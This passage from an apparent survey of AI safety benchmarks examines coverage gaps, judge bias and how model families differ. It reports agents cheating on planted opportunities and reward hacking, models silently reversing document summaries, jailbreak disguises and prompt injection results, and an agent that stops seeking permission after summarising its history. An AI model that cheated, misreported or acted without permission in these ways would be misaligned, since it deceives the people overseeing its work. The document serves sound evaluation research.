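To pass validation, a candidate prompt must fall within the benchmark's scope, its source material must support its label, and a language model must rate its quality highly enough. The scope requirement limits new prompts to the subject area of the older benchmark used for comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it could also exclude a danger that the older benchmark missed.

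A "steering panel" of three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families then answers the prompts. The generator writes harder or easier prompts depending on the panel's results. The pipeline discards prompts that all three models pass or all three fail, which could remove a prompt that only Claude models would fail.

Results from a larger panel of models from the same three families help determine the final set of prompts. The selection formula favors difficulty, novelty, diversity and, above all, separability, which is p(1 − p) for a prompt that a share p of the panel passes. With ten models, separability is 0.25 if five fail, 0.09 if one fails and zero if none do. A prompt that only one panel model fails therefore scores much lower on separability than one that half the panel fails. A prompt that only GPT or Claude models fail scores zero on separability, because neither family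 is on the panel.

An experiment with the steering panel provides the strongest evidence that this matters little. Deniz and colleagues regenerated the benchmark after replacing the three small models with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which refused 76.8% of prompts on average, compared with 58.6% for the original panel. The two versions ranked the tested models almost identically (a Kendall's τ of 0.928), and the average refusal rate differed by 0.1 percentage points. Separate runs with the original panel agree about as closely, so changing the panel had no more effect than rerunning the pipeline.

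This is good evidence about the steering panel, but the researchers did not vary the source material, the gates, or the larger panel that selects the final prompts.

#### What the gates removed

SSP-Bench's safety pool contained 4,656 prompts after deduplication and validation, and the final selection kept 1,768 of them. Deniz and colleagues do not report how many prompts had already been rejected by the time the pool was counted. The caption to their table of generation statistics defines a pass rate, but the table does not include one.

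The selection step removed 2,888 prompts, or 62% of the pool. The paper does not break these down by category or by the families that failed them, so readers cannot tell whether one family benefited more than the others.

The researchers compared their selection with random samples of the same size. In the selected safety set, 94.2% of model pairs had scores more than one percentage point apart, versus 85.2% in the random samples. The selection made models easier to tell apart, but these figures do not show whether it changed which models looked safest.

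Two people labelled 200 prompts from the final safety set as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5%. A similar check of the rejected prompts would be more useful for finding coverage gaps. Developers could run a sample of the rejected prompts on every target family and see whether any family fails them more often than the prompts that were kept.

### Failures that the rubric does not name

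A prompt can pass every filter and still provoke a failure that the judge doesn't count, because the judge follows a rubric that defines failure. If the rubric only covers help with harmful requests, the judge may pass a dangerously wrong answer to a parent's innocent question about a child's medicine. The benchmark then includes prompts about children's medicine, but family X's failures on them don't lower its score.

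In SSP-Bench's privacy test, models received documents containing invented personal details, and a program checked whether those details appeared word for word in the answers. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed a phone number but added dashes, so the program found no exact match and marked the answer as safe.

When a language model regraded the answers and also looked for reworded leaks, Haiku's safe rate fell from 53.9% to 44.4%, moving it from first to sixth of 24 models. Most other models changed much less. The Qwen 3.5 models' rates rose by 4 to 7 points, largely because the original grading program had counted details in their visible reasoning as leaks even when the final answer left them out. The two methods still ranked the models similarly overall (τ = 0.862), so a high correlation doesn't rule out a large change for one model family.

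A missing category in the judge's rubric can have a similar effect. Deniz and colleagues regraded their safety results with LlamaGuard 4, a model whose fixed policy has no category for manipulation, harassment or toxicity. The average safe rate rose from 75.1% to 96.0%. The gap between Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o shrank from 57 points to 7, although the models' overall ranking stayed much the same.

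The missing categories explain only part of this change, because LlamaGuard 4 also requires stronger evidence to label an answer unsafe. The absolute figures are also doubtful, since GPT-4o's safe rate with the original judge is 42.0% in this comparison but 68.0% in the paper's main results.

Bloom's developers measured agreement between a judge and human graders, but if both use the same rubric, they can agree and still miss a failure that the rubric leaves out. An incomplete rubric is easier to repair than a missing prompt, because developers who have kept the answers can add the missing failure to the rubric and grade the answers again.

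### Judges that favour their own family

Even with a complete rubric, a judge may score models from its own family too highly. This is hard to measure, because a GPT judge's high scores for GPT models could reflect either bias or good performance.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations by using human ratings as an independent measure of quality. In simplified form, their model is

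judge's score = a + b × human score + s + f.

Here a reflects how lenient the judge is in general and which quality it is grading, and b is how closely its scores follow human scores. Self-bias, s, applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and family bias, f, applies only when another model in the judge's family wrote it. If a is 0, b is 0.8 and s is 0.25, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another family's equally good answer 0.40.

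The researchers collected answers to 596 prompts, using nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families. Three people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then graded the same answers.

| Judges | Self-bias | Family bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Positive | Positive |
| Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Almost none | Positive |
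| Llama 3 8B | Negative | None found |

Mistral judges showed no family bias either. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than equally good ones from other models, especially when grading whether an answer was faithful to its source.

The biases were small. Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe the self-bias as comparable to a 0.02 difference between two models' scores. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so a difference of that size could change a ranking. The main pattern persisted when the researchers allowed for answer length, used other statistical models, or replaced the human ratings with those of judges from other model families.

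The method depends on good reference ratings. If the human raters miss real differences in quality, the model may count those differences as bias. The three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but a measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.28, partly because most scores were high.

A single estimate for a model family can also hide differences between its members. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a different bias, the tendency to prefer an answer based on whether it comes first or second. It was 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Family bias might vary less, but it isn't safe to assume that a result for one judge applies to other models in its family.

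The largest limitation for safety testing is that Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out potentially harmful prompts. The study also used older models and graded general quality, so researchers cannot use its estimates to correct a safety benchmark. However, the child-safety results from CAREBench suggest that some family leniency occurs in safety grading too.

If a judge misses more failures from its own model family than from others, that family will look safer than an equally safe rival. Developers could estimate how much the judge's miss rate differs between families by having people grade a sample of answers from each family, including answers the judge marked as safe. Where human grading is too expensive, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families.

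## Whether model families have different weaknesses

A coverage gap can favour one model family over another only if the families fail in different situations. Recent tests give some idea of how much those situations differ.

### Level and profile

Two model families can differ in level, with one safer in every category, or in profile, with each safer than the other in some categories. Only a difference in profile gives a family a characteristic weakness.

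A simple formula separates the two. Let R(f, c) be the failure rate of family f in category c, and write it as

R(f, c) = m + L(f) + D(c) + I(f, c).

Here m is the average over all families and categories. L(f) is how far family f's average lies above or below m, and D(c) is how much harder or easier category c is for all families. I(f, c) is the remainder. If the remainder is always zero, developers can leave out any category and the families will keep the same order and the same distances between them.

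In the earlier example, family X's remainder for children's medicine is 11.2 points and family Y's is −11.2, so omitting that category reverses their order.

A large remainder doesn't always change how the families rank. If one family failed exactly twice as often as another in every category, the remainders would not be zero, but the safer family would still rank first on any selection of categories. Testing the premise fairly therefore requires looking for reversals in the ranking.

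### Tests on which the order holds

Some families do come out ahead on several tests at once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, covers 17 safety benchmarks. Three of the models it reported on in November 2026 have results for the same three tests:

| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
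| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse figures are the chance that a single attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds. The reward hacking column gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated to get a good result on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The models are in the same order in all three columns, so a benchmark that dropped any one column would still rank these models correctly.

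In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI found an even larger difference in how vulnerable models are overall. It searched four models for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found 448 in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any of the five domains tested, so the results can't show where either model is weakest.

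The ranking changes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to iAfrica, a news site that reported the tracker's launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest models to compromise, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. But on reward hacking, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so Google's best model ranked eighth or lower.

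This comparison mixes different Gemini models. The reward-hacking figures are for Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%), Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), and Argon or Carbon might cheat less than any of them. But if either was tested for reward hacking, it must have ranked behind at least seven rival models. The evidence for a reversal between Google and Anthropic is therefore reasonable, though the two scored nearly the same on prompt injection.

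Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron was also the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest that month. Its poor results look more like low overall safety than a single weakness.

### Nine agents in ten kinds of work

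*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports reward hacking in enough detail to measure level and profile separately. Nine agents attempted difficult assignments in ten categories, most of which contained a planted opportunity to cheat. In one assignment, the agent has to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent that notices the pointer has cheated only if it tries to read the file.

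For most categories, the score is the percentage of runs that contain a cheating attempt. The overall score is the plain average of the ten. Six of the categories show how much the agents differ:

| | Maths | Drawing | Menial computation | Knowledge work | Board games | Software | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 82 | 0 | 80 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 39 |
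| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 90 | 43 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 56 | 100 | 94 | 34 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 93 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Applied to all 90 rates, with each agent treated as a family, the formula attributes about 30% of the variation to the agents' levels and 33% to the difficulty of the categories, leaving a remainder of 37%. Chance would account for only two or three of those 37 points even if each rate came from just 20 runs. Some of the remainder is an artefact, because an agent that already cheats every time can't do worse in a harder category, but it also includes some very clear reversals.

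Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have nearly the same overall score. Grok always cheated at board games and DeepSeek never did, but DeepSeek cheated on 68% of software engineering tasks and Grok on 15%. A benchmark with only one of these categories would give a badly misleading comparison.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are even closer overall, and omitting a single category can put either one ahead. Without the drawing category, Fable's average falls to 41% and Astra's rises to 53%, so a generator that omitted drawing competitions would make Fable look considerably more honest. Without menial computation, Fable's average is 46% and Astra's is 42%, which would make Astra look more honest.

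Claude Opus 5.5's lead is much harder to overturn. Its ten cheating rates add up to 112 percentage points, compared with 390 for Muse Spark, the runner-up. Reversing the order would take three more categories in which Opus always cheated and Muse never did. Gaps in coverage therefore matter most for models whose overall scores are close.

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score only shows that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. They also chose the categories themselves. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the team first noticed this kind of behaviour while running a different benchmark on freelance work, where an agent might use image generation to fake a 3D rendering. That observation partly led to the safety test.

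#### Another test of cheating

Three of these agents also have reward-hacking results from Gray Swan, as iAfrica reported them:

| | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both cheating tests put Opus far ahead, but they rank Gemini and Grok, whose scores are closer together, in opposite orders. The tests may use different scenarios, software and definitions of cheating, and the figures do not show which of these caused the reversal.

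### Models and their families

These results show that individual models have different weaknesses. It is less certain that families do, because models in the same family can differ as much as models from different families. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated at drawing or knowledge work, while Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 90% of drawing runs and 100% of knowledge work runs. At board games, GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 82%.

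Models in the same family do share a few patterns. The two GPT-6 models and the older GPT-5 never cheated on a software task. Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) each cheated in at most 2% of board games. The study of supportive conversations described earlier also found that each family kept its own pattern of behaviour in all seven areas the study covered. However, CheatBench includes only two or three models per family, so some shared patterns would appear by chance.

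The software around a model can change how often it cheats and at which tasks. Each agent normally ran in its developer's own harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 to a general-purpose harness, its average cheating rate over nine categories rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, and it went from never cheating at writing or drawing to cheating every time. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed (51.7% and 49.2%), even though its cheating rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% at board games.

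Profiles also change from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated on either of the two visual tasks, while Gemini 3.8 Flash always did. This is partly because older models found fewer of the planted clues, so they had fewer chances to misbehave. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found.

A family's weakness can also shrink between versions. GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate was 47% on CheatBench, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.8% on Gray Swan's test. The three models that took both tests had rates 1.2 to 2.7 times as high on CheatBench, so the change of test probably doesn't explain a fall this large, and the newer Astra probably does cheat much less. A benchmark built around a family's known weaknesses can therefore go out of date when the developer releases the next version.

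### Topics and disguises

How testers divide up the situations can affect whether a model family appears to have a characteristic weakness. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Chinese developers on harmful content in Chinese. They broke an internal safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement about each, giving 538 plain queries. They then disguised these queries in 21 ways to produce another 8,877. Three models judged each answer, a fourth settled disagreements, and human experts checked samples.

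| Share of unsafe answers | Plain queries | Disguised queries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.93% | 11.68% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.12% | 13.65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.86% | 30.05% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.35% | 24.87% |

DeepSeek was the least safe on plain queries and Kimi was the least safe on disguised ones. The plain-query result is weak evidence, because DeepSeek gave 18 unsafe answers and Kimi gave 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were far more disguised queries, and Kimi's disadvantage on them is clear.

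Yang and colleagues conclude that the order of the models changes with the category of risk, and it does, but only modestly. When they grouped the disguised queries into seven topics, Kimi had the highest rate of unsafe answers in every topic except sexual and vulgar content, where DeepSeek was worst at 32.11%. The average over the four models also varied little by topic, from about 18% to 24%. The models differed mostly in their overall rates of unsafe answers.

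The differences were sharper when the researchers grouped the same queries by how the harmful request was disguised. Kimi was especially vulnerable to one kind of role-play (59.6% unsafe) and to prompts that reversed the sense of a claim (45.0%). DeepSeek was more susceptible to requests for answers as code and to several kinds of encoding. Qwen and MiniMax mostly resisted role-play but were vulnerable when the harmful words were broken up or hidden in the text.

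A generator could therefore propose every topic on a long list of harms and still miss the situations that best distinguish these models. Published categories are usually topics, so a benchmark can look complete even if all its prompts take the same form.

The comparison covers one model from each developer. Each model answered every query once, with its reasoning mode switched off. The results may not hold for other models in the same families.

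### Eight benchmarks and three factors

A much larger set of models gives a better idea of how common different profiles are. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of up to 192 models to eight existing safety benchmarks. They analysed the results with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

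For each benchmark, they assume that a model passes a prompt with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates able models from less able ones. When θ equals b, the model passes half the time.

This formula allows models to differ only in their overall level of safety. If a is positive, a model with a higher θ has a better chance of passing each prompt in the benchmark than a model with a lower θ. A characteristic weakness within a benchmark would be a group of prompts that a generally safe model fails and a less safe model passes, which would not fit the formula.

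The researchers estimated eight abilities for each model, one per benchmark, and used factor analysis to find out how many underlying dimensions the abilities have. If models differed only in level, a single factor would explain nearly all the variation. Across the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47%, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that defined them:

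| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

The three factors are distinct, but not all of them are independent. Refusal strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a fairly strong one with contextual harm (0.65). The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of the standard test supported three and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they cannot clearly choose between these results. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

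The clearest reversal is between benchmarks of harmful requests and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless questions that look dangerous. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77) because they refused too much. If a language model writes only harmful requests, the resulting benchmark won't measure over-refusal and will favour whichever model family refuses most.

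Models with the same scores can still fail on different prompts. Of 8,911 pairs of models, 41 had abilities that a short test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in such a pair still got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, because a model does not answer identically each time, and this result does not prove that the differences fall into meaningful groups.

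The analysis is strong evidence that models cannot be placed on a single scale of safety. But it treats each model as a separate test-taker, so it does not show whether models in the same family have similar strengths and weaknesses.

### A weakness outside the usual list of harms

Lists of harms usually describe what a model might help someone do, so they have no obvious place for a model that quietly changes what a document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested for this by asking models to summarise documents whose main claim contradicted the models' beliefs, such as medical misinformation.

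They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the claim, which the model would accept in one and reject in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. The researchers then calculated

gap = faithful summaries of agreeable claims − faithful summaries of disagreeable claims,

with both terms as percentages. They ran 22 versions of models from eight families. Every aligned model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, so the basic weakness seems to be shared.

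The models' behavior on safety topics varied widely. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model reported the opposite of the source, without telling the reader, in 46.9% of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 1.3% of cases but refused to write a summary in 46.6%. Gemma-3 27B often added an open disclaimer (24.4%), which the study counts as acceptable.

Tulu and Claude had almost the same overall gap, at 31.2 and 32.3 points. A judge that treats every refusal as safe would pass many of Claude's failures but could still catch Tulu's. A judge that checks only for harmful content might pass both, because reversing a dangerous claim usually makes it harmless. Readers may also disagree about whether refusing to summarise misinformation is a failure. A refusal is at least visible to the user, whereas a silently reversed summary misleads the reader about what the document says.

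It is too early to call any of these habits a family trait, because size and training method explain much of the difference and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The gap was 7.2 points for the small Llama-3.1 model and 26.1 for the large one. In the large Tulu-3 model, it rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points during preference training alone. These failures are still a good candidate for a missing category, since they are frequent and models differ in how they fail.

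### When every family has the same weakness

The best evidence against large differences in weaknesses between model families comes from SSP-Bench, the regenerated benchmark described earlier. Deniz and colleagues found that the same categories were hardest across families. If that were true of safety in general, leaving a category out of a benchmark would seldom change how models rank.

SSP-Bench's result doesn't rule out differences between families, because a category can be the hardest for every family and still be much harder for one of them. In CheatBench, for example, mathematics has the highest average cheating rate of the ten categories, but the rates range from 52% to 98%. SSP-Bench's selection step also makes it less likely to include prompts that defeat only one family. Even so, its result is a reason not to assume that every family has some large weakness of its own.

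A weakness that seems specific to one model family can also turn out to be shared. In late 2025, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, looked for agents that had solved tasks in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, by finding the solutions online. It found three cases with GPT-5 and one with o3, both OpenAI models, and none with the Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it tested. Four cases are very few, and the number of attempts varied by model. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models for a wider range of shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

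Two models' errors are correlated when a situation that defeats one is more likely than average to defeat the other. Results from red-teaming competitions suggest that this is common among AI agents. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes a contest covering 50 agents and ten laboratories, in which between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. Violations occurred in about 4% of chats. One figure is a share of attacks and the other a share of chats, but the overlap still looks much larger than chance would produce, though at least half of the attacks did not carry over.

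No family is free of such failures. In a later prompt injection competition, people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model had some failures (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

If a benchmark omits a weakness that all model families share, rather than one characteristic of a single family, every family looks safer than it is, and comparing their scores doesn't reveal the omission. The ranking may still be correct, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how often it fails, not just whether it is safer than a rival.

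An omission can mislead readers most about the safest model. Without mathematics, Claude Opus 5.5's average on CheatBench would fall from 11% to 6%, while Grok 4.7's would fall only from 78% to 76%. Opus would rank first either way, but readers would think it cheated about half as often as it did.

The Chinese benchmark has a more extreme case. On plain queries, all four models gave unsafe answers less than 4% of the time, so a test without disguises would make them all look safe. When a disguise hid a phrase in the first letters of the text, the models gave unsafe answers 91% of the time on average. For the average to be that high, even the most resistant model must have failed at least 64% of the time.

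Yang and colleagues tested seven automated judges on the same answers and found that they shared the blind spot, recognising between 1.33% and 26.43% of the unsafe ones. Ignoring false alarms, the best judge would have reported a failure rate of about 24% and the worst about 1%. In this case, a generator could produce the right situation, all four models could fail in it, and the published scores could still show them as safe.

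## Measuring what an existing benchmark leaves out

Researchers have tried to find out what a benchmark omits by comparing it with lists of known risks, newly written test cases, and the concepts that a language model represents internally. These comparisons give very different figures for coverage because each uses a different standard for what a complete benchmark would contain.

### Mapping benchmarks onto a list of attacks

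The simplest method is to list everything a benchmark might test and check off what it does test. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for deliberate attacks on language models. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. Merging duplicates, including one attack that appeared under 29 names, left 2,521 distinct attacks. The final list has 507 kinds of attack, including 106 that the researchers added because none of the papers mentioned them.

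The researchers arranged the 507 kinds of attack in a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's possible aims: to get harmful text, to make the model take unauthorised actions, to steal information, or to disrupt the service. The columns are the defences that an attack gets around, such as the filter on incoming text or the model's training to refuse. They then read each benchmark's documentation and marked the cells it covers.

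The paper audits three main benchmarks. HarmBench tests whether a model will produce harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test how well agents resist prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions). According to the paper, the three have no cells in common, but its own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. HarmBench covers four other cells, two of them only partly, so the three benchmarks together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if the partly covered ones are excluded. Three further benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells.

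| Attacker's aim | Cells covered | Kinds of attack in covered cells | Kinds of attack in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 4 of 6 | 364 | 377 |
| Unauthorised actions | 1 of 6 | 45 | 68 |
| Stolen information | 1 of 6 | 0 | 35 |
| Disrupted service | 0 of 6 | 0 | 27 |
| Total | 6 of 24 | 409 | 507 |

The benchmarks therefore cover 25% of the cells but about 81% of the kinds of attack. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, because the number of kinds of attack in a cell partly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to that cell. But counting cells gives a cell with one kind of attack the same weight as a cell with 125.

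Neither figure reflects how often each attack occurs or how much harm it does. The share of untested situations, p in the earlier formula, has to be weighted by frequency, because the 18 uncovered cells could include most real attacks or hardly any. The grid also doesn't measure how often each model family fails in those cells, so it cannot show whether the gaps affect a ranking.

One uncovered column contains attacks on a model's internal workings. Many of these attacks require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Outsiders can download the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Claude or GPT. A benchmark that omits these attacks could therefore make model families with public weights look safer than they are.

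Filling the row for disrupted service would require a different kind of scoring as well as new prompts, because all six benchmarks assess the model's output without measuring the computation used to produce it. In one published attack, the target model used up to 46 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and still gave the correct answer. A judge that reads only the answer would pass this response.

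#### Errors in the list

An outside list can also have omissions. None of the 507 kinds of attack falls in the cell for stealing information through hidden instructions, although InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for such attacks. Iyer and colleagues think the cell is empty because of limits in their collection of papers.

A language model, Gemini, also classified 95% of the distinct attacks. Human experts checked 200 of its classifications and judged 92% correct. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the same 200 attacks and chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%.

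Gemini's omissions are more worrying than its misclassifications. An expert who checked 13 of the papers found 85 attacks, and Gemini had extracted 76 of them. The nine it missed were all lesser-known attacks, even though the papers described them in as much detail as the famous ones. This resembles the bias toward familiar ideas that limits generators. The researchers acknowledge that if Gemini had missed a whole category, nobody would have noticed.

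These errors are less likely to affect the figure of 6 in 24, because people designed the grid and placed the benchmarks in it by hand. That figure depends more on which benchmarks they chose to audit.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) audits many more benchmarks against a coarser list. It compares 40 benchmarks for AI agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026, with ten kinds of risk. A risk counts as a main target if testing it is one of the benchmark's stated aims.

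| Risk | Benchmarks with it as a main target |
|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
| Escaping human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Hidden instructions | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests | 4 |
| Pursuing a goal in unacceptable ways | 4 |
| Effects on the physical world and wider systems | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Robustness failures here include acting on invented information, letting an early mistake spread through a long plan, and behaving safely in one situation but not in an equivalent one. Seven of the benchmarks include some cases of this kind, but none was designed mainly to test for them.

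The larger collection also shows that an audit of six benchmarks can miss coverage that exists elsewhere. SafeRAG, one of the 40, has a category for denial of service, which belongs in the row that Iyer and colleagues found empty for the six benchmarks they examined.

Two auditors can also read the same benchmark differently. Iyer and colleagues say AgentDojo fully covers information theft through hidden instructions, while Li and colleagues list hidden instructions, but not privacy, as its main target. Both readings are defensible because AgentDojo contains some tests of data theft but is not mainly about privacy.

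Counting the benchmarks for a risk, or simply marking it as covered in a table, can make coverage look better than it is. Seven benchmarks target memory, for example, but none tests what happens when an agent runs out of room for its conversation history and has to summarise it. The summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", after which the agent stops asking for permission. According to Li and colleagues, this has happened in real use. The failure requires no attacker, and any agent that works for long enough will have to summarise its history.

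The settings are also narrow. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified test environments, and 26 allow the agent only a fixed set of tools. An agent may pass such a test because it lacks the means to do harm.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the first author decided which risks each benchmark covers. Three language models then reviewed the decisions for all 40 benchmarks and five related projects. For 99.1% of the decisions, none of the models suggested a change. Li and colleagues warn that this figure overstates how reliable the decisions are, because the models saw them before giving their own views.

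Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed (Kendall's W = 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.94). The risks a benchmark covers could therefore determine which model looks safest. But the four benchmarks also differ in their scoring and test environments, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Who and what the list is for

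A grid of attacks covers only cases where somebody is trying to make the model misbehave. A parent who asks how much medicine to give a child isn't doing that, so family X's weakness in the earlier example doesn't fit in any cell, however finely the researchers divide the grid.

A benchmark has a threat-model coverage gap when the users it tests for differ from the users a system serves. A hospital chatbot could pass every test involving criminals and still give bad advice to worried patients. Failures with ordinary users can be common. According to Li and colleagues, the agents in OpenAgentSafety behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks with an opportunity for harm, even when the user's request was benign.

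Some benchmarks take their risk categories from outside AI research. AIR-Bench 2024 took them from regulations and policies, and AIR-Bench Live draws them from new laws. Like the incident records behind SSP-Bench, laws can supply risks that a language model would omit, but they cover only the harms that legislators considered.

### Turning a benchmark into rules

A list of test cases does not easily show which ones expose the same weakness. A prompt about email may require the same safeguard as one about banking, but a different safeguard from another prompt about email. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups failures by what would prevent them. Its system, SafeAudit, treats a failure as covered by a benchmark if a safety rule derived from that benchmark prevents it.

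SafeAudit tests agents in environments, each of which is a simulated setting with its own tools, such as an email account. For each environment, it works as follows:

1. A language model reads each test case in the benchmark and writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that should prevent the failure.
2. The system tries each rule on the agent and keeps the one that makes the most test cases safe. It sets those cases aside and repeats the process on the rest. People then remove rules that duplicate one another.
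3. Another language model, called the enumerator, lists sequences of tool calls that a user's request might trigger and identifies where each could go wrong. It then turns these patterns into new test cases.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the first rule added to its instructions. The cases it handles safely drop out, and it attempts the rest with the next rule, and so on.
5. The uncovered rate is the number of cases that are still unsafe after the last rule, divided by the number of new cases.

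In one example given to the enumerator, a user asks the agent to forward a financial report to "the billing head". The agent searches the contacts and finds two people with that title, an employee and an outside contractor. It picks the first result and sends confidential documents to the contractor. A rule about checking ambiguous recipients might prevent this, but a rule against opening suspicious links would not.

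Chen and colleagues applied the method to four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers explicitly harmful ones, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of outside tools and services. The twelve environments include email, health, travel, harassment and online shopping. Each environment had 7 to 20 rules when GPT-4o mini was the target. The enumerator wrote 500 new cases for each environment, based on 25 patterns.

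The average uncovered rates over each benchmark's four environments were:

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, but the rate was above 20% in 19 of the 36 combinations of environment and target, and it never reached 20% on AgentHarm. AgentHarm's rates may be low simply because rules for refusing openly harmful requests carry over well to new cases. The low rates do not necessarily mean that the benchmark is broad, since its drugs environment is based on only five distinct harmful behaviours.

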